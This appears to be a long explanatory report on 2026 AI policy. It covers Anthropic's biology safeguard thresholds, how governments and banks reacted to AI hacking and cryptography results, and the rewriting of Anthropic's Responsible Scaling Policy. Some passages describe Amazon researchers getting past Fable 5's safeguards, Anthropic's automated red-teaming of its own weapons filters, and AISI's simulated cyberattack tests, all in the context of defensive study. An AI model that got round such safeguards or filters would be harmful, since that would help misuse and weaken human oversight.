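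Provisional safeguards are also hard to remove. The laboratory trial gave Anthropic some reason to relax them for models like Claude Opus 4, but by the time it was published the company was concerned with stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still treats the biology threshold as crossed, while acknowledging that it is difficult to be sure. Anthropic judged that the models were below a higher threshold, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but added extra safeguards anyway. Each decision is reasonable, but together they mean nobody has had to show that the original safeguards were necessary.

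Precaution also requires safeguards that a company can build. Anthropic was able to put the 2025 safeguards in place, but for higher thresholds it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

An early-warning margin gives a lab time to build safeguards. The lab sets an alarm below the threshold and starts preparing when a model reaches the alarm level. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the stricter safeguards while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. As a result, the safeguards were ready for Claude Opus 4.

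The planning exercise shows that one new model can use up most of a safety margin. Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiplied people's scores by 1.53, which left a margin of 1.27 below the 2.8 limit. Claude Opus 4 multiplied them by 2.53, covering almost four-fifths of that margin in one round of testing. Another gain of the same size would have gone well past the limit. Planners should therefore base the size of a margin on how far models might advance while the lab runs its next test and builds the safeguards.

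### Experts and combinations of tests

Experts can judge a model that has saturated every written test. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so the company relied more on performance trends and on staff reports that are "inherently subjective". It is unclear how far to trust such judgements.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists knew the work best but did worst, with 30% and 40%. Their ranking is uncertain because the group was so small,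 but all three groups wrongly expected a clear benefit from AI.

Experts also disagree. When three chemists rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could help develop a weapon, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model was probably below the higher threshold. But it criticizes the company for relying on slow, subjective ratings from a few people, and for not asking outsiders to check its biology judgement. With so few raters, replacing one could change the result. A larger panel would help, but it could be slower, and slowness was also a problem with the laboratory trial.

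Using several kinds of evidence reduces dependence on any one of them, but the results can conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts, on biology tasks done on a computer. The laboratory trial that found no clear benefit came out the same month. The computer-based study was smaller, with 57 novices, and tested a different part of the problem. AI can remove much of the knowledge barrier while leaving the difficulty of working with cells and equipment. Making a weapon requires both knowledge and laboratory skill, so the laboratory result is closer to what Anthropic's threshold describes.

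A lab with several tests needs a rule for combining them. If Anthropic had treated the threshold as crossed when a model passed any one of its biology tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have triggered the safeguards with its virology score. If it had required a model to pass all of them, Claude Mythos 5.1 would still not have triggered the safeguards in September 2026. One test measures whether a model can design DNA that evades the screening used by DNA suppliers, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test reflects real danger and plans to drop it. If a model had to pass every test, dropping this one could by itself move a model across the threshold. Before it sees the results, a lab should write down how it will combine its tests and what happens to the rule when it retires one.

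## How did governments and banks respond to the jumps in AI hacking and code-breaking in 2026?

The capability jumps of 2026 also upset plans that had little to do with AI. Banks and government departments had long-range plans for defending their computers and replacing old encryption, which mostly assumed that attackers would be human and that quantum computers were a long way off. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In late November and early December, AI discoveries in mathematics cast doubt on some of the encryption that protects the internet. Officials improvised much of their response to the first jump, but for the second they could speed up the replacement of old encryption that was already under way.

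### The first days after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 to 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

On the same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The meeting came together quickly partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry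 meeting. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders that Friday.

The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported that the Bank of England had put Mythos Preview on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which was already due to meet within a fortnight. The group's members include the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, two insurers, the financial regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

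On 15 April, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do work that once took rare expertise. They asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (the government's certificate for basic defences), and join a free service that alerts organizations to possible attacks. They acknowledged that the government recommended the same measures against ordinary hackers. An American law firm's memo of the same date, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Warnings to Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), similarly recommends faster software updates, tighter access controls and better detection, and acknowledges that none of this is new.

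The jump had made existing weaknesses easier to exploit, and the old measures still addressed them, so the sensible revision was to carry out the same measures sooner. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, added some pressure. Natalie Black of Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services that it expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and would contact them to check their progress.

### How far the evidence supported the alarm

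Bessent and Powell acted before anyone had published an independent test. They had Anthropic's own account of the model, which the company had discussed with US officials before the announcement. That was limited evidence, but a meeting does little harm if the alarm is false.

Ministers in London had better evidence because Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview. The model completed an average of 22 steps of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, against 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, which centred on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

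AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which presumably include those of the banks whose chiefs Bessent had summoned.

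Kendall and Jarvis cited AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable than any it had assessed before, along with AISI's shorter doubling time, but left out this caveat. Their wording was therefore stronger than the evidence. Their advice still fit the evidence well, because AISI's networks lacked basic defences and most firms that received the letter probably had more in common with those networks than a large bank does.

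Some experts thought the episode was exaggerated. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called it a public relations success for Anthropic and pointed out that a security firm had found some of the same flaws with older, cheaper models. He also accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack, and Epoch AI found a clear jump in the second skill.

A bank that postponed work because of AISI's caveat would have gained less than eight months. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's better-defended network. The caveat was correct in April, but it described the test more than any lasting limit on AI, and planners should have expected AI models to improve before banks strengthened their defences.

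### Washington starts to clear models

In the United States, the larger change was in who decides when a model may be released. President Trump's administration had opposed regulating AI developers, but he was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

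The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access. Under the order's own terms, this part does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

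Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary system. Anthropic and OpenAI both had new models ready before then.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted defenders. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people without giving details of its security concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*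 describes the order as the administration's first requiring an AI company to restrict a model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same flaws when the company tested them. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company still built a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

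On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders but didn't mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For those 18 days the United States had in effect used export law to run a licensing system for two AI models, less than a month after the president had disclaimed one.

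Nearly all the evidence that the government overreacted comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have known something they didn't disclose. But Anthropic's broader criticism, that the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a safeguard failure is, holds either way. Without one, neither side could point to a level at which the government should step in. The company had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the release, but this didn't prevent the dispute because nobody had settled what result would count as failing.

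Anthropic is now drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a failure on how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort each attack still takes, and how easily others could find the same method. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

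On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. Officials had requested the limited release after seeing the company's plans, and OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a "short-term step" and argued that it should not become the long-term default. During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). This went well beyond the voluntary early access in the June order. OpenAI assessed the model as below the highest hacking threshold in its safety framework, so the government was holding back a model that the company's own policy would have let it release. The administration approved general release, and OpenAI began it on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported.

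The two delays were of similar length, 18 days and 13, but Anthropic's was much more disruptive because its customers lost a model they had started to build on, while OpenAI's customers were waiting for a new one. A government that wants time to examine a model does less damage if it does so before release.

### Which responses lasted

| Response | Date in 2026 | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
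| US meeting with bank chiefs | 7 April | Emergency measure | Single meeting |
| Bank of England briefing | April | Use of a standing group | Group continues |
| British letter to firms | 15 April | Existing advice, made more urgent | Regulator followed up |
| Draft US order with up to 90 days' access | Due 21 May | Lapsed proposal | Replaced by a 30-day version |
| US order on AI security | 2 June | Change to standing plans | Voluntary testing system and clearinghouse |
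| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Emergency measure | Lifted after 18 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Emergency measure | Ended after 13 days |

Bank regulators mostly announced intentions. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that on 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said regulators would continue to consider effective ways of supervising banks' use of such models. This caution was reasonable because the next model might change the problem again. American regulators also already required banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures. That capital protects a bank whether the attacker is a person or a model, so it didn't depend on an AI forecast.

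Days after the June order, administration officials also reportedly told the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations, which will make planning harder. A British bank can read AISI's results and caveats, but an American bank may have to rely on what developers publish or what officials choose to tell it.

### A migration planned over many years

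The plan for replacing existing encryption was much older and more detailed. Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key and prove their identity with digital signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s how a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems in common use, although nobody has built one yet. Governments therefore want to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers.

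The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, including ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Federal agencies originally had until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which requires the most important systems to switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, while the rest keep the 2035 date (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The White House budget office then told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October, NIST published advice on putting the most sensitive systems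 first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). The rule is stricter for national security systems, where anything new that agencies buy from 1 January 2027 must already use quantum-resistant methods. Google has set its own target of 2029.

So before the mathematical discoveries of late November, the US government had already shortened the timetable once and decided which systems should go first.

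### What Anthropic's lattice results changed

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a new attack on problems closely related to those that NIST's standards rely on. The attack would need a quantum computer, and its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected of any attack.

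That is bad news for the standards in the long run, but it doesn't break them. A growth rate describes what happens as problems become very large, but an attacker needs a method that is practical at the key sizes people use. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic reported no practical consequences for today's security systems but "somewhat less" confidence in the mathematics over the long run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, reviewed the work and agreed that the attack breaks neither ML-KEM nor ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep migrating.

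NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. An agency that stopped halfway through buying new equipment would be left with the old methods, which a large quantum computer would certainly break. If it continues and lattices fail later, it will have to migrate twice. Anthropic's result narrows the advantage of the new standards but does not remove it. The result also gives agencies a reason to buy systems whose encryption they can replace again, which many of them needed anyway.

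### A warning without published evidence

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's papers, US officials urged everyone to move faster, but for a different reason. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA disclosed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. They didn't say which systems were affected or what the companies had found.

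Many readers connected the warning with the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin found no clear link, since the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. Britain's NCSC has since confirmed that the unpublished discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers. The NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods that it doesn't approve for government systems, including some that websites and software publishers use widely, but it didn't call them broken. For operators that can't upgrade yet, it suggested longer versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. This suggests a weakness somewhere in the encryption that organizations are phasing out, though outsiders can't confirm it.

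Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the faster move to new encryption methods. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was rare and had surprised him. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. In Britain, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, wanted organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and most others to take a measured approach.

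Organizations are right to be wary of evidence they can't examine, particularly when firms that sell migration services welcome the news. But in this case officials asked them to do sooner what they already had to do. If the discoveries turn out to be minor, a firm that hurried will have spent money early and perhaps made some mistakes, but it will have bought only what it needed. A secret warning that asked organizations to abandon the plan would deserve much more resistance.

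### Changing the speed of a plan

Encryption shows clearly how a new forecast can change a deadline and nothing else. Foreign governments and criminals can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting them. An organization therefore has to switch well before the old method fails:

latest safe year to finish = year the old method fails − years the data must stay secret

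Suppose an agency must keep its records secret for ten years and expects its old encryption to fail in 2045. It has to finish replacing that encryption by 2035. If a discovery moves the expected failure to 2040, it has to finish by 2030. In general, a change in the forecast moves the deadline by the same number of years, while the goal, the standards and the order of work stay the same.

If the expected failure moves to 2035, the agency needed to switch methods by 2025 and is already late. It should still switch quickly, because each further year on the old method exposes another year's records, and it should start with the records that must stay secret longest.

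Signatures are different because a forgery made on a future machine can't fool a computer today, which may be why the June order allows an extra year for them. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The January 2027 purchasing rule stops agencies from adding to this problem while they work through their old systems.

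Agencies need people and money to meet the earlier deadline. If the old and new deadlines both fall at the end of their respective years, an agency planning in mid-2026 had about nine and a half years to migrate its critical systems under the old date and four and a half under the new one, so it has to work roughly twice as fast. The government made this more manageable by moving the date only for the most important systems. It could do so because it had sorted systems by importance. With a single deadline for everything, it would have had to speed up all of them or none.

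### What prepared organizations had in place

Mythos Preview and the encryption warning both exposed organizations that didn't know what technology they were using. A company can't install an urgent update on a program it has forgotten, so Sullivan & Cromwell's memo starts its advice on updates with a complete and current list of devices and applications. The NSA told operators to begin by listing where they use public-key cryptography. Such a list takes months to compile and is useful whichever software flaw is found or encryption method fails next.

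When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had repaired less than 1% of the thousands of serious flaws it had found. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank who now runs a consultancy, told Kutler and Weldon that most financial institutions had no one clearly responsible for how quickly flaws get fixed and no way to sort so many of them.

By May, the organizations in Epoch AI's count were recording about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in 2025. If a bank's workload rose that much and its team had 20% spare capacity, the team could handle only about a third of the new flaws (1.2 ÷ 3.62), and the backlog would grow by about 2.4 weeks of normal work every week. Hiring can't close that gap quickly, so the bank needs a rule for which flaws to fix first and someone with the authority to apply it.

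Only some organizations benefited from early access to the model. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase missed the Treasury meeting, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had planned to offer the model to British financial institutions in April, but at the end of May the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks still hadn't worked out access. Britain had a standing forum and a government institute that could test the model, but neither could give British banks the tool their American competitors were using to find flaws in their own systems.

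Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company that sells the remedy, told Otto that organizations should know where they use encryption and have a plan to replace it without disrupting the business. He expects this to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff. The June order on AI security had already addressed part of that problem by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also told the budget office to find out whether existing federal grants could pay for AI tools that detect flaws, but provided no new money.

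## Why did labs rewrite their long-term safety commitments?

Banks and government departments mostly responded to the jumps of 2026 by doing planned work sooner, while the labs changed what they had promised. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework behind the stricter biology safeguards of May 2025. The company keeps old versions online and logs each change. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

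### The promise of 2023

Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy when language models were essentially chat programs, to address dangers that didn't exist yet but could arrive quickly. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a degree of capability with safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

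Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew what those models were like. As a stopgap, it promised to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below. The blank levels were a weakness from the start, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready means little if nobody has defined the safeguards.

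The promise also had escape clauses, provisions for when a commitment may be set aside. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

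### Two years of small revisions

After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported some shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one subject weren't designed to show the required safety buffer, which was meant to leave room for a model trained with six times as much effective computing power.

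These were minor failures, and the company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help now triggered further testing and faster preparation, rather than automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

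Each change had a sensible reason, but some came just before the original commitments would have applied. On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. Less than two months later it released its first model under level 3 safeguards, with level 4 still undefined. On 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that level 3 security had to stop, reasoning that novices seeking a weapon would more likely trick the model than steal it. That is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month the company first had to meet it.

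Some revisions expanded the commitments. Anthropic, for example, added thresholds for models that could speed up AI research and for models that could help state weapons programmes.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite besides the ambiguous biology tests. It had hoped that reaching each threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competition and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the higher levels' requirements alone.

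One argument for rewriting the commitments was that if one lab pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It rejected the option of filling in its policy's undefined levels with requirements it could easily meet, which it saw as contrary to the policy's spirit, and replaced the system of levels instead.

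Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends that every leading developer do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The two lists differ little for the existing biology threshold, where the company promises to keep or improve its current safeguards, but they differ greatly for AI that automates research. There, the industry-wide recommendations call for a strong argument that no user, thief or insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, including the lab's own chief executive and attackers backed by leading states. The company's own plans consist mostly of projects, such as ambitious security research and complete records of AI development.

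Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of dated goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report assessing the danger from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. If part of the argument is that rival models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

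Outside review became compulsory only for reports that cover a model able to automate or greatly accelerate research and that omit too much for an independent researcher to judge them. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to publish their comments.

Anthropic began inviting reviews before the rule applied. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. This is real accountability, since companies rarely pay attention to public rebuttals of their safety cases, let alone assist them, but a bad review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

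### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. The conditions concern "highly capable" models, the policy's term for models that pass the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model, it must delay developing and releasing its own until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. This duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work takes six months and the lead is three months, the duty ends before the work is half done.

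It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are weaker. This condition gets harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose there are four, and Anthropic is 80% confident about each. If its doubts about them are independent, its confidence in all four is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

To be 90% confident in all four, a lab would need to be about 97% confident in each, which is hard when they concern another company's unreleased models.

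If a rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, another clause requires the company to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

None of this applies to a close race in which at least one rival has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and the company has no duty to delay in such a race.

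### Four amendments in five months

Version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Both were modest improvements.

Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause harm far beyond that of Covid-19. Now a model has to be able to replace scarce specialists, but harm comparable to Covid-19 is enough. The capability requirement is stricter and the harm requirement is looser, so it isn't obvious which version a model would trigger first.

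The threshold for AI research caused the most trouble. In version 3.0 it was the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, addresses a subtler problem. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the rate without any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count. It looks for progress at double both the pace it would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

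It also explained what doubling means. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the rate of progress means two years' growth in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a Risk Report. It also reduced the group of employees who must be shown the complete report from all staff with ordinary clearance to about 200 people. Anthropic said it narrowed access because some information is sensitive and the company is growing.

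On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold, based on expected future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model alone had not met it. So the July revision did not keep Anthropic from meeting the threshold, though a suspicious reader might have thought that was its purpose. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December.

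### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post explaining the change, he says they were originally meant as a "forcing function", a rule that makes a company work urgently on protections because it can't proceed without them. He had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, since around the first level 3 release or earlier. He had concluded that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also regrets that Anthropic let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast", that is, committing to stop alone whatever its rivals did.

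Karnofsky argues that binding promises are hard to write well, can pull effort towards the wrong work, and may slow only the developers careful enough to keep them.

The changelog strongly supports his point that a clear threshold is hard to write. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026 and revised it in April and July. That is five formulations in 21 months, from people who were trying to get it right. Dropping the pause did not remove the difficulty, because Version 3 still needs the threshold to decide when outside review is compulsory and when the appendix applies. The rewrite made less depend on the threshold but did not make it clearer.

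There is also some evidence that binding rules distorted how labs spent their effort. The three-month testing rule led to hurried tests. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a study of isolated computer networks, which no binding rule required, so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements it thought would do more good. A strict requirement might have kept staff on a project they doubted was feasible.

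The argument that a pause would slow only careful labs remains untested, because no lab has yet paused alone for long while a less careful one overtook it. Anthropic's old policy also partly addressed this concern in its 2024 footnote, which let the company relax its safeguards if a rival had none. Anthropic could have kept the pause, moved the footnote into the main text and specified who would decide when it applied.

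Critics thought the promise was valuable because keeping it would hurt. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had disputed that the company had ever promised not to advance the state of the art, but had told the reader that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The reader exempted Karnofsky, whose remarks had seemed consistent. Another reader objected that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

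Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but "they decide what is a good argument". He sees some value in the softer duties, namely regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which the board or the Trust can refuse approval.

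The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic's own review of what had worked. The company credits the old policy with making it develop better filters against weapons requests, which it built while a release depended on them. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a week. If a missing safeguard blocks the release, finishing the safeguard six weeks late costs $60 million, so managers will pay a lot to finish it on time. If the company only has to record the missing safeguard in a public log, they have much less reason to.

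The timing also looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its older threshold for AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy on the same day it gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was open about wanting to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than quietly breaking a promise. But anyone who had relied on the promise lost it just as it was about to constrain the company.

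Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's influence on different grounds. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, they tell the firms they turned down, and those firms soon take an interest in it. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now wants the industry to slow down. According to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company delayed its latest model on 30 November by at least six weeks.

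Karnofsky's side can fairly point out that a company stopped even though it had no duty to. Critics counter that management can end a delay it chose, and the February text gave nobody else the right to insist on one.

### How the Roadmap has fared

Anthropic offered the Roadmap as a replacement for the old forcing function, so the Roadmap's record is a direct test of the rewrite. The table combines the current Roadmap page with Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals.

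| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no new goal to follow |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met with two projects |
| First results from those projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | May deadline moved to September, then broadly met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
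| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find weaknesses better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Complete, AI-monitored records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new areas added |

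The testing goal is the most impressive because Anthropic set a demanding standard and published the numbers. It had promised to develop an internal method of getting past its biological weapons filters that would beat the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders paid to do the same. Anthropic tested its automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system did better than the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, taking one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. The company finished almost three months early.

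Anthropic's other successes were easier. It had been "highly confident" that it would write the data report and start the security projects, and both were first steps towards harder work. It counted the isolated-network project as broadly achieved, although it had put little effort into the physical security controls that the original description included.

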